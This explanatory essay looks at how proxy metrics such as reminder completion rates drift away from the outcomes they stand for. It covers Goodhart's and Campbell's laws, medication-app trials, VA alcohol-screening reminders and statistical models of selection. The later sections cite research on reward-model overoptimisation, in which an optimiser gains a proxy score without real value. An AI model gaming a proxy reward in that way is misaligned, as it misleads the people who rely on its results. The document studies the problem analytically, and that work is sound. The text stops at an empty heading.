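# How software metrics such as completed reminders diverge from what users value

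## What a proxy metric is and how software comes to optimise one

A proxy metric is a recorded number that stands in for an outcome that is harder to measure. Software produces such numbers easily because it records every tap, click, star rating and closed ticket in a database. Companies use them to decide which version of a product to keep, what to show each user and which teams to reward. Often the number and the outcome people wanted go up together, but sometimes only the number does.

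Suppose a woman sets a reminder on her phone: "take the blood pressure pill at 8". Her purpose is her health. The act that serves it is swallowing the pill, and the phone has no sensor for that. It does register a tap on a button labelled "done". When the tap arrives, the app changes one field in the reminder's record, the completion status, from "open" to "done". At the end of the week an analyst on the app's team divides the reminders with that status by all the reminders that fell due, and puts the result, the completion rate, on a dashboard. The chain runs:

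health → pill swallowed → tap → completion status → completion rate

Each arrow can fail independently of the others. A doctor may have prescribed the wrong dose, so the pill does little for the user's health. The user may tap the reminder without taking the pill, or take the pill and not tap. The final division can also mislead, because if she deletes the reminder in irritation and the analyst counts only the reminders that remain, her missed pills are left out of the calculation and the completion rate rises.

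The completion rate here is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that people use in place of an *intended outcome* that is harder to measure. For the app's team, the intended outcome is that the user takes the pill. A cardiologist would treat pills taken as another proxy, this time for blood pressure. People therefore need to name the intended outcome before they can judge whether a metric is good.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system, team or person selects for higher values of the proxy. A manager who looks at the completion rate once a quarter and changes nothing exerts none. A team that picks whichever of two notification texts has the higher completion rate exerts a little, and software that picks the highest-scoring of several hundred variants for each user every evening exerts a lot.

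### How the number becomes the objective

The most direct way to make software optimise a proxy metric is to train a model on it. Engineers collect past reminders and label each one 1 if the user tapped "done" and 0 if she did not. They then adjust the model's parameters until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. The trained model estimates how likely a user is to tap "done", given what the app knows about her and the reminder's timing, wording and whether the phone buzzes once or keeps buzzing. The app sends each user the version with the highest estimate. Nothing in this procedure measures whether she took her pills. If some people clear notifications by reflex on the morning train, the model will give high estimates to reminders that arrive then, and those estimates will be correct as predictions of taps. The new taps then enter the next round of training data. All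 of this can happen without anyone on the team intending it or knowing about it.

Teams also select between versions of a product by hand, using A/B tests. The software randomly assigns each user to version A, usually the current one, or version B, which contains some change, and the team compares the average of a chosen metric in the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in age, forgetfulness and everything else, so the team can attribute any difference beyond random fluctuation to the change.

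Suppose 10,000 users get each version, and on a given evening 70% of group A and 73% of group B tap "done". The standard error of the difference is about 0.64 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.75 to 4.25 points, so the team ships B. The team can conclude that B increases taps, but not that it leads users to take more pills. For every hundred reminders, the three extra taps could reflect three more pills taken, three more careless taps, or four more careless taps and one fewer pill taken. One such decision matters little, but a team that runs fifty tests a year and keeps every winner is repeatedly selecting for taps.

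A metric can also come to be optimised without any software, when someone attaches a reward to it and people pursue the reward. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse*, a lecture on performance measures, describes a financial services firm with a struggling helpline. The firm set its call-centre agents a target number of minutes per customer query and tied their bonuses to it, and the agents soon found that they could hit the target fairly accurately. The lecture also covers the usual advice on setting objectives, such as keeping them within people's control and giving them a clear timescale, but that advice doesn't help if the measure itself is the wrong one. Companies can face the same kind of incentive. If an insurer paid the maker of the reminder app by completion rate, the maker would have a reason to care more about whether users mark reminders complete than whether they take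 their pills.

People sometimes optimise a proxy without intending to cheat. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) calls it *surrogation* when meeting a performance target becomes a substitute for achieving the intended outcome. In its example, a firm tracks progress by customer survey scores, and employees will probably come to believe that the strategy *is* to maximise those scores. These employees would not see themselves as gaming the metric. The same could easily happen to a product team that has looked at one completion rate every week for two years.

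In practice, the three arrangements combine. A team with a quarterly target for the completion rate may run A/B tests to choose between models trained on taps, and each arrangement adds to the pressure to optimise the proxy.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for what may follow when software optimises a proxy, comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England from 1968, when the question under debate there was whether national income and interest rates could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the Bank's 1970 research found a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions.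 It also used the finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank credit, reasoning that if the relationship held, interest rates alone could keep money stable.

After the new regime arrived in 1971, the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime itself, which had led banks to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the borrowed money straight back. Such deposits count towards £M3 like any other, much as tapping a reminder without taking the pill counts towards the completion rate. The equation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, stayed stable.

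Goodhart noticed that other countries had the same experience. Estimated money equations performed badly in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's preferred measure. He made this observation in what he called a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the revised papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to contain the law. Goodhart originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

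This is thin evidence. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account, describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. He grants that the oil shock, a property boom and bust and volatile interest rates would have weakened the relationships anyway. The evidence therefore depends on the contrast between chosen and unchosen measures, and luck may explain part of that contrast. Each country had picked the measure with the most stable record up to then. The best record usually owes something to luck, so some loss of stability was to be expected even if nobody changed their behaviour.

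According to the same account, people under a target adjust their behaviour to meet it, but the authorities who set the target also want to show that it has been met. They may therefore ignore manipulation they notice so that they can claim a success, a point that later retellings tend to omit. An app team that has just reported a record completion rate to its director has a similar incentive to ignore its suspicion that many "done" taps don't reflect completed tasks.

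The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion through his work on evaluating social programmes. He put forward versions of it from 1969, and the best-known appeared in an occasional paper at Dartmouth College (Campbell, 1976). Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the social processes it is used to monitor. For example, he thought achievement tests could be good indicators of learning under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value and damaged the teaching once scores became its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably has scholarly precedence.

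The software blogger alexwlchan argues in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* that Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure, while Campbell's is about the social pressure and corruption that a measure brings with it. The post also repeats a remark by Cat Hicks that people in technology who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Campbell's law does seem to fit call-centre bonuses and quarterly targets. It fits a model trained on taps less well, because there is no official to corrupt and nobody to persuade or frighten, only a statistical regularity under pressure. Goodhart's law covers both situations, so it is reasonable to use his name for the general case.

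Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, generalised the remark well beyond central banks. His *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a critique of audit in British universities, and supplied the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more that everyone expects a student to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another, even if every degree is awarded accurately. Similarly, if every user had a completion rate of 99%, the rate would be useless for finding the people who need help, even if users recorded every completion honestly.

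### What the law leaves open

Later statements of Goodhart's law are stronger than his original wording from Sydney. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, whereas Hoskin's rule applies to "every" measure. The entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's open-science glossary goes further and defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, with no target involved. That is a separate claim, and a doubtful one for an app whose users never see the completion rate and whose makers never act on it. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the term has been stretched so far that its meaning may be unclear.

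Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition is more useful to someone building software. The failure occurs when people use a metric to improve a system "to such an extent that further optimization is ineffective or harmful". This implies that optimising the metric helps up to some point. Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's gives a way to calculate where that point is, or whether a given team will reach it. That depends on the mechanism behind the failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several.

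Goodhart's law also leaves open how badly a metric will fail. When a team works to increase taps, the number of pills taken might rise more slowly than taps, stay level, or fall. All three outcomes are consistent with the law, but a sensible team would keep the change in the first case and withdraw it in the last. In Goodhart's own example, the £M3 equation was no longer useful for control, but £M3 still carried information about inflation. After the equation failed, £M3 growth surged and fell back before inflation did the same, and most British monetarists concluded that broad money was the aggregate to watch after all.

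### A record that starts out wrong and one that gets worse

A completion rate can differ from the number of pills taken for two reasons. The record may be wrong before anyone optimises it, because people forget to tap or tap by accident. Optimisation may then make it worse. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) similarly distinguishes the problem of specifying metrics that are closer to the true goals from that of preventing the use of a metric from distorting the system. He calls the two problems distinct but interrelated, and adds that some forms of the trouble are unavoidable given what metrics are.

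In an invented example, a team changes its app so that the reminder buzzes every five minutes until the user taps "done".

| Out of 100 reminders | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tap, pill swallowed | 63 | 70 |
| Tap, no pill (false completion) | 7 | 18 |
| No tap, pill swallowed | 12 | 6 |
| No tap, no pill | 18 | 6 |
| **Completion rate** | **70%** | **88%** |
| **Pills swallowed** | **75** | **76** |

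Before the change, 19 of the 100 records are wrong, but the errors partly cancel, so the completion rate is only five points below the share of pills taken. After the change, it is twelve points above. Of the 18 extra taps, a net eleven are false completions (items marked done although the pill wasn't taken), six record pills that people were already taking but not logging, and one reflects an additional pill. The change helped slightly, but the dashboard shows an improvement 18 times as large as the real one.

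The two problems also need different remedies. Turning off the buzzing would still leave the team with 19 wrong records. Checking the record once, at the start, gives no lasting protection. A team that audited its taps before the change, as trials of medication reminders can do by comparing them with other evidence, would have found nine in ten genuine. After the change, only about eight in ten are genuine, so the audit is out of date.

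## What a completed reminder records and what it misses

Each reminder in the buzzing example fell into one of four cases, depending on whether the user took the pill and whether she marked the reminder "done".

| | Ticked "done" | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Act done** | She takes the pill at the kitchen table and taps. | She takes the pill at the table while her phone is charging upstairs. |
| **Act not done** | She taps on the train, means to take the pill at home and forgets. | She sees the alert, ignores it and misses the dose. |

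If a user takes her pill but leaves the reminder open, the app keeps alerting her. That is usually a nuisance, but a user with a poor memory might trust the open reminder over her own recollection and take a second dose. If she marks the reminder complete without taking the pill, the app stops alerting her while she still needs the reminder. If she misses the dose and leaves the reminder open, the record is accurate but doesn't show why she missed it. She may have forgotten, run out of pills, or stopped because they made her dizzy, and a better reminder helps only if she forgot.

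How much a tick tells the app's team depends on three rates. Let *q* be the share of due pills that people take, *s* the share of taken pills that they tick, and *f* the share of missed pills that they tick anyway. Then:

completion rate = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

Before the change in the buzzing example, *s* was 0.84 (63 of the 75 pills that were taken) and *f* was 0.28 (7 of the 25 that were missed).

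Suppose everyone has these same ticking habits. If a user takes 95% of her pills, about 98% of her ticks are genuine. If another user takes 30% of his, only 56% of his ticks are genuine, because he has many more missed pills to tick by mistake. Ticks are therefore least reliable for the people it is most important for a medication app to identify.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap in completion rates equals the gap in pills taken multiplied by (*s* − *f*), which is 0.56 here. A new version that got people to take ten more of every hundred pills would raise the completion rate by 5.6 points, which understates the gain but shows its direction correctly. Comparisons become less reliable when the change being tested also alters how people tick off reminders. The five-minute buzzing, for instance, raised *s* to 0.92 and *f* to 0.75.

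### Tasks that don't fit the four cases

*Building a Benchmark for Task Progress in Digital Assistants* (Liono, Trippas and colleagues, 2019) defines a task as work that has a goal, a progression and a completion status. A simple reminder app stores only the status. That suits taking a pill, which is either done or not, but many items on a to-do list can be partly done. Someone who has written half a report can't record that progress in the app. She may tick the reminder because the hard part is over, or leave it open because the report isn't finished, and two people at the same point could easily choose differently.

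Other tasks become obsolete. Suppose a user sets a reminder to call the plumber, and the leak turns out to be the neighbour's. She no longer needs to call, but the reminder stays on her list. If she ticks it, the completion rate includes a call she never made. If she leaves it open, the app counts a failure, and if she deletes it, it may drop out of the calculation. All three are sensible ways to use the app. The same happens when someone else in the house makes the call.

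A tick also doesn't show how well the user did the task. Someone might tick "Check the smoke alarm" after pressing the test button or after only glancing at the ceiling. Someone has to decide what counts as doing a task like this before anyone can judge whether the user did it.

Users sometimes tap "done" only to silence a reminder. For someone in a meeting whose phone keeps buzzing, it may be the nearest button that stops the noise. If the app has only that button, it creates the same record whether the user finished the task or just wanted quiet. Adding "later" and "no longer needed" buttons would let users separate these cases, though a user in a hurry may still press whichever button is easiest to reach.

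The software can even mark a task complete without the user tapping anything. In an account of its research on digital assistants, Microsoft (2019) pointed out that some systems let tasks expire after a set time. A task may still be active when it expires, in which case the system records a false completion. Expiry dates do address a real problem, because users add new tasks without retiring old ones, and their lists grow until they are a burden to manage and of little use.

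### What the software has on record after the alert

A reminder's log contains a fair amount of information about what happens up to the alert, but little about what happens afterward. In *Analyzing and Predicting Task Reminders*, Graus and colleagues (2016) studied logs from Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant. They focused on reminders set for a particular time, the most common type, and sorted the tasks behind them into a taxonomy. The time a user created a reminder strongly predicted when she wanted the notification, and adding the reminder's text improved the prediction.

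The text and notification time record what the user planned. She supplies both before the alert goes off, so a model can predict them very well without containing any information about what she did next. Graus's thesis, *Entities of Interest* (2021), describes the same result as predicting when the task "is scheduled to be executed". That can differ from when the task is done, since a person can schedule a call for three o'clock and make it at five, or not make it at all.

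The time of a tick is also a poor guide to when the task was done. *MS-LaTTE* (2021), which introduced a Microsoft dataset on where and when people do their tasks, noted that users often record completion later and in a different place. Someone might run four errands in town and tick them all off at home that evening. The ticks would correctly show that the errands were done, but an app that learned from their times and locations would start sending reminders about the dry cleaning at home in the evening. The dataset avoids this problem by labelling each task with a judgement of where and when people are likely to do it, though these labels don't record what a particular person did.

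White, Hassan Awadallah and Sim (2019) note in *Task Completion Detection* that users have to mark tasks complete by hand and that to-do software usually lacks a task's true status when it sends a reminder, so reminders interrupt people about things they have already done. The researchers trained models to estimate, before an assistant sent a notification, whether the task was complete.

The tasks were millions of commitments that consenting Cortana users had made in email, such as a promise to send a report by the end of the day. The models drew on the time since the task began, the wording of the task, email activity, notifications and the user's history. As one would expect, people finished commitments with urgent wording sooner, and made telephone calls sooner than they finished tasks that required investigation. The mix of weekdays and weekend days since the promise also made a difference.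 The models were more than 80% accurate.

That is a useful result, but accuracy above 80% is hard to judge without knowing how many tasks were already complete when the alert was due. If people had finished 70 of every 100, a program that always guessed "complete" would be right 70% of the time. The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. An unnecessary alert about an email wastes a few seconds, but if the software wrongly infers that someone has taken her heart medicine, it withholds a reminder she needs.

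Email also suits this method because a sent report is recorded in the same system as the promise to send it. Swallowing a pill leaves no record in the phone, so a model for pills would have to rely on the user's habits and past ticks, which brings back the problem of training on taps.

### Medication apps and blood pressure

Trials of medication apps can measure outcomes that an app's own log doesn't record, because researchers can take blood pressure readings as well as ask about pills. *Association of a Smartphone Application With Medication Adherence and Blood Pressure Control* (Morawski et al., 2018) reports the best-known of these trials, MedISAFE-BP, which randomly assigned 411 adults with poorly controlled high blood pressure to use the Medisafe reminder app or go without it for 12 weeks. Medisafe, the app's maker, paid for the trial.

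People with the app reported following their prescriptions slightly more closely. Their score on an eight-point adherence questionnaire rose by 0.4 points, while the comparison group's didn't change. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by about 10 mm Hg in both groups, with no significant difference between them. At the end, 35.8% of the app group had their blood pressure under control, compared with 37.9% of the comparison group.

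The trial can't show that people ticked off pills they hadn't taken, because the adherence score came from a questionnaire and the comparison group had no app in which to tick anything. It does show that a questionnaire score, arguably a closer measure of pill-taking than a tap on a notification, can rise without any visible benefit to blood pressure.

There are several possible reasons. People who know they have been given a reminder app may describe themselves as more diligent, whether or not they are. The improvement may also have been real but too small to affect blood pressure, which is plausible for 0.4 points out of eight. Some patients may have been taking their pills as prescribed but at too low a dose, which a reminder can't correct.

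The large fall in both groups also complicates the result. The researchers recruited people with high readings, and unusually high readings tend to be followed by lower ones even if nothing else changes. Joining a blood pressure study may also have made everyone more careful. If the comparison group improved for these reasons, there was less room for the app to lower blood pressure further. Twelve weeks is a short time to change a habit, although most blood pressure drugs show their effect within that time.

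Medisafe's funding is a reason to be cautious about the self-reported gain, but it is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect on blood pressure, since that result was unfavourable to the company.

Other trials found that adherence and blood pressure improved together. *Specific hypertension smartphone application to improve medication adherence in hypertension* (Márquez Contreras et al., 2019) reports a trial of an app in Spanish primary care that measured adherence with electronic pill containers that log each opening. Patients with the app took their medicine more regularly by this measure, and more of them had their blood pressure under control. *Mobile health applications for the management of primary hypertension* (Gong et al., 2020) reports that app users in China improved more than patients under usual care on both adherence and blood pressure.

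An opened container is still a proxy, since a patient can open it and take nothing. But opening it every morning for months without taking the pills is much more trouble than tapping a notification. The Spanish result is therefore better evidence about pill-taking than a questionnaire would be, and the blood pressure readings support it. These trials don't invalidate MedISAFE-BP, because the apps, patients and surrounding care all differed, but they do rule out the general conclusion that reminder apps improve only the record of pill-taking.

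### Alcohol reminders in Veterans Affairs clinics

Hospitals and clinics also use reminders. An electronic clinical reminder is a prompt in a patient's record for staff to do a task, with a form for recording it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health system for military veterans, uses these reminders to make sure staff ask patients about alcohol. The questions come from the AUDIT-C, a three-question test scored from 0 to 12. A high enough score triggers another reminder for a clinician to offer brief counselling, which includes advice to drink less or stop.

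Alcohol screening was a success by the recorded figures, with rates above 90%. In *Limitations to implementing alcohol screening with an electronic clinical reminder*, Williams, Achtmeyer and colleagues (2012) examined how staff did the screening behind those figures. Four researchers sat in on appointments at nine primary care clinics in the north-west of the country and took handwritten notes as 58 nurses and health technicians cared for 166 patients. Staff who screened patients aloud typically did not ask the questions as written. Many opened with a disclaimer or reworded the questions, and some explained that the subject was sensitive. In some clinics, patients filled in a paper form and staff copied the answers into the reminder later.

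The score depends on how the questions are worded. The test's questions cover how often and how much a person drinks. If a nurse instead says "you don't drink much, do you?", some patients who would have scored high on the original questions will say "no". She then enters a low score, the reminder closes and no prompt for counselling appears. This case belongs in the "done and ticked" cell because she did the screening and recorded it, but the patient has lost most of the benefit.

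Staff had understandable reasons for this. *Factors underlying quality problems with alcohol screening in routine care* (Williams, Achtmeyer and colleagues, 2013) combined the same observations, which included 74 screenings, with interviews of 29 staff at five more clinics. Those interviewed thought that dealing with unhealthy drinking was an important part of care, but they had received no standard training in how or why to screen. They had learned of the software from an email announcement or a colleague's demonstration, and they said they changed the questions to make patients more comfortable. Awkwardness and lack of training seem to explain much of the poor screening, and both could cause it even in a clinic with no target, so this doesn't look like a simple case of people gaming a target.

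The quality of screening also seems to vary by place. *Stepped-Up Alcohol Screening in the Veterans Affairs System*, by Kunins, discusses research comparing the scores in clinic records with the same patients' answers to a mailed survey. The odds of a mismatch were up to 11.7 times as high in one regional network as in the reference network, and about twice as high for Black patients as for white patients. A national screening rate above 90% does not show either difference, and Kunins commented that high rates of screening "are not equivalent to high-quality screening".

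#### From recorded counselling to drinking

Counselling is a harder test of the record than screening, because it is supposed to change something researchers can measure later. *Evaluation of an Electronic Clinical Reminder to Facilitate Brief Alcohol-Counseling Interventions* (Williams, Achtmeyer and colleagues, 2010) describes an early experiment at a single clinic with two hallways. The researchers picked one hallway at random, switched on the counselling reminder for its clinicians and sent them one email about it. At the time, the VA had a national performance measure for screening but none for counselling.

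Over three years, 2,640 patients on that hallway screened positive for unhealthy drinking. Clinicians used the reminder for 398 of them, or 15%. Only 156 of those patients had any counselling on record. For most of the others, clinicians used the reminder for questions about past treatment, and in 25 cases the clinician recorded that alcohol had not come up that day. An analyst who took "reminder used" to mean "patient counselled" would have overstated the counselling by a factor of two and a half.

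Patients on the hallway with the reminder were no more likely to cut their drinking to a healthy level. Among patients with a second test at least 18 months after their first, 40% on that hallway had done so, compared with 43% on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence about counselling, because only 6% of the patients who screened positive on the reminder hallway had any counselling on record. It is better evidence about the effect of adding a reminder alone.

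The VA later added a performance measure for counselling, which allowed a much larger study. *An early evaluation of implementation of brief intervention for unhealthy alcohol use* (Williams, Rubinsky and colleagues, 2014) covers 30 VA facilities in the six months after the measure began. The researchers found 22,214 outpatients who scored 5 or more on the AUDIT-C, of whom 6,210 (28%) had another test 9 to 15 months later. They counted unhealthy drinking as resolved if the new score was below 5 and at least two points lower than the first.

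Of the 6,210 patients, 1,751 had counselling on record. After adjustment for differences between the groups, drinking had resolved in 47% of patients with recorded counselling and 48% of those without it (*p* = 0.50). On this evidence, recorded counselling did not predict whether a patient's drinking resolved.

The Recovery Research Institute's widely accessible summary of the paper, *Brief Intervention Reduces Unhealthy Alcohol Use in Veterans*, has a title that contradicts its text. The text reports no significant difference and concludes that counselling did not appear to work in this study. It gives 48% with counselling and 47% without, the reverse of the paper's adjusted figures, though the gap is one point either way. The summary also reports that the share of patients with counselling on record ranged from 0 to 68% between facilities, and that the result was much the same among patients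 with less severe drinking, for whom brief counselling is mainly intended.

Earlier trials had found that brief counselling in primary care reduces drinking. The recorded counselling may have shown no such association because it was less thorough than the counselling in the trials. A clinician can complete the record after giving one sentence of advice at the end of an appointment. Some patients without an entry may also have received advice, the "done but not ticked" case, which would make patients with and without an entry more alike than they appear.

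The comparison also has weaknesses. Patients with recorded counselling drank more heavily and had worse health, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Nearly three-quarters of the patients who screened positive had no follow-up test. The outcome was another AUDIT-C score, probably taken in the same clinics where staff tended to reword the questions, and random errors in an outcome make a real effect harder to detect. The Recovery Research Institute also suggests that being asked about alcohol may have prompted patients in both groups to drink less. The study therefore shows that nobody could safely have used the recorded counselling rate to estimate how many veterans were drinking less, but it doesn't show that counselling failed.

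Evidence from the VA is mixed. An earlier observational study looked at a facility with eight clinics where clinicians already used reminders routinely. They used the alcohol reminder often, and its use was associated with better scores at follow-up. The study lacked random assignment, so the clinicians who used the reminder, or the patients they used it for, may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that the same form can mean more in a clinic where people take it seriously. *Documented brief intervention not associated with resolution of unhealthy alcohol use* (Williams, Lapham and colleagues, 2016) again found no association, this time among VA patients with HIV.

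Recorded counselling has since become far more common. The Hospitalist reported in 2026 that clinicians counselled 77% of men and 75% of women whose score met the VA's threshold of 5, but under 2% of patients who reached only the lower threshold for their sex. The sharp drop suggests that clinicians follow the VA's rule closely. The figures don't show whether the counselling itself has improved.

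A trial in Catalonia illustrates what researchers can and can't learn when they use the record of completed reminders as the outcome. Coma and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback to improve adherence to 10 clinical recommendations in primary care*, compared reminders that appear during the appointment with monthly feedback to clinicians. They measured the share of reminders that clinicians resolved. The odds of resolution were 1.29 times as high with reminders during the appointment. For example, if clinicians resolved 30% of reminders under monthly feedback, they would resolve about 36% with reminders during the appointment.

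Because the Catalan trial was randomised, it is good evidence that the timing of a reminder changes what clinicians resolve, but it doesn't show whether patients were any healthier. The VA researchers could compare the record with a second drinking score, while the Catalan resolution rate has no comparable check. That doesn't make the Catalan result misleading, because some resolved reminders may be very close to the care they stand for, but a reader can't infer the size of any health benefit from 1.29.

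### When a tick is a fair record

A ticked reminder is most reliable when the task is a single act with a clear end and the person ticks it straight afterwards. "Send Anna the report" is a good example, and so is "Take the pill at 8" if the phone is within reach of the pillbox. "Talk to the patient about drinking" is a bad one, because a ten-second remark and a proper conversation both count, and the clinician has to judge her own work while the next patient is waiting.

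What a person gains by ticking a box can also affect whether the tick is accurate. The clinicians who recorded that they hadn't discussed alcohol had little reason to claim they had, since their clinic attached no incentive to the form. A user whose phone will buzz until she taps "done" has a reason to tap it even if she hasn't taken her pill. Even when people tick honestly, they can inflate the total by choosing easier tasks.

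Where possible, a team can avoid the problem by using a record that the act itself produces, such as a sent email, a laboratory result or the opening of a pill container. These records can also mislead, but producing a false one takes more effort than ticking off a reminder. If the team only has ticks, it can ask some users what they did.

How reliable the record needs to be depends on how the team uses it. The user's word is usually enough to decide whether to stop tonight's alert, because she knows better than anyone whether she has taken the pill. To compare two versions of an app, the team needs some assurance that neither version changes people's ticking habits, which is doubtful for any change to the alert or the button. To claim that the app lowers blood pressure, the team needs blood pressure readings.

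## Why optimising a proxy can widen the gap

Suppose a team working on a reminder app compares two new designs with the current one. Design A sends each reminder when the user is likely to be free. Design B repeats the alert until the user responds, and lets her mark the task "done" with one tap on the lock screen. The figures are invented, and each column covers a week in which 100 reminders fall due.

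| Out of 100 reminders | Current design | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Done and ticked | 54 | 60 | 58 |
| Ticked but not done (false completions) | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| **Total ticks** | **57** | **63** | **75** |
| Share of ticks that are genuine | 95% | 95% | 77% |

With design A, people do six more tasks and ticks also rise by six. With design B, they do no more tasks than before, but ticks rise by 18. Four of those ticks are for tasks people were already doing but not logging, and the other 14 are false completions. A team that chooses by completion rate ships B and loses the six extra tasks people would have done with A.

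The current design and design A each record three fewer ticks than tasks done, while design B records 15 more. Checking a sample of ticks against what people did would expose the problem.

False completions were easier to produce than real ones. The team had to work out when each user was free to get six more tasks done, but it only had to move a button and repeat an alert to get 14 more false completions. Where this is the case, a team that tries many designs and keeps the highest scorer will often end up with something like B. Some simple models show how much value is lost this way and when the loss does real harm.

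### Picking the highest score

Let *V* be the real value of a design, meaning how much it improves the intended outcome compared with an average design. Let *E* be the error, which covers everything else that moves the score, such as a lucky test week or a change in ticking habits. The team sees only the proxy:

*P* = *V* + *E*

Suppose *V* and *E* each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that they are independent, so knowing a design's value doesn't help predict its error. The team tries a number of designs and keeps the one with the highest *P*.

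| Designs tried | Expected *P* of the winner | Expected *V* of the winner | Expected *V* if the team could choose by *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's value is always half its score. *V* and *E* have the same distribution, so when their sum is high there is no reason to credit one more than the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. The share of a high score that reflects real value is

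Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had a quarter of the variance of the value, 80% of the winner's score would be real. If it had four times the variance, only 20% would be.

In this model, the gap between score and value widens from 1.09 to 1.77 as the team goes from 10 designs to 100, but value rises too. The team does better by choosing on the proxy than at random, and it gets about 71% of the value it would get if it could see *V*. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which real gain and waste grow in fixed proportion and, for a large number *N* of candidates, the gain in score grows only as √(2 ln *N*). Each tenfold increase in the number of designs therefore raises the score by less than the last.

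The main danger here is overestimating the benefit. If the typical difference between designs is two pills per hundred reminders, the best of 100 designs will appear to add about seven pills but will really add about three and a half. A company that paid for the work because it expected seven would be disappointed, though its users would still be better off.

#### A weaker correlation with no harm done

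In this model, the correlation between *P* and *V* is 0.71 across all designs but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because those designs have similar scores and most of the remaining differences between them are noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

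Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign*. The measure stops distinguishing among the best candidates, but the goal keeps improving. A falling correlation is therefore weak evidence of damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes tracking a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward and treats a drift towards zero as a warning. It also compares how far each reward has risen since the start. This comparison is more useful for deciding whether to stop, since it would show whether true reward was still rising.

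Majka and El-Mhamdi also let value and error depend on each other. In the normal case, the average value of designs that score above a high threshold grows in proportion to the threshold, at the rate

(Var(*V*) + Cov(*V*, *E*)) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*) + 2Cov(*V*, *E*))

where Cov, the covariance, is negative if designs with larger errors tend to have lower value. With variances of 1 and no covariance, this gives the half in the table. Their proof assumes that value varies more than error, and the assumption matters. If the error had a variance of 4 and the covariance were −1.5, the rate would be −0.25, so higher scores would go with lower value. But a proxy like that would be negatively correlated with value from the start, and a team could find this out with an ordinary check before optimising anything. With normal distributions the relationship is a straight line and never changes direction.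 For value to rise at first and then fall, something else has to be going on.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors may be more common than they would be under a bell curve. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is an example, because a group of people with an enormous total fortune probably contains one billionaire. Height is not heavy-tailed, so a group with an enormous total height probably contains a lot of people.

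*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how this affects selection. It assumes that error and value are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that extreme values of *V* are much rarer than extreme errors. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises, the average value of the designs that reach it falls back to the average for all designs. A very high score is then almost certainly the result of a huge error, and because the error is independent of value, the score does not indicate whether the design is any good.

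If *V* is still normal but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³, designs that score above 10 have an average value of about 0.3, and designs that score above 30 have an average of about 0.1. In the earlier model, a score of 10 implied a value of 5. Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for light tails. Stricter selection raises value without limit if extreme errors are rare enough and independent of value, and value has no upper limit.

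El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew a rough rule from their analysis of heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of *ρ*, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can become counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, a team would need a correlation of 0.99995, which few product metrics come near. The rule depends on heavy tails, and with normal errors a team could be far more selective.

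Whether software metrics have heavy-tailed errors depends partly on how people define them. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, which limits its errors, but a count of completed tasks has no upper limit. A user who imports an old list and clears it in one swipe can add 5,000 completions in a second, and a design that makes this easier could win a test because of a few such users. Capping each user's count would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help with design B, whose 17 false completions are spread across ordinary users.

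#### Errors that depend on value

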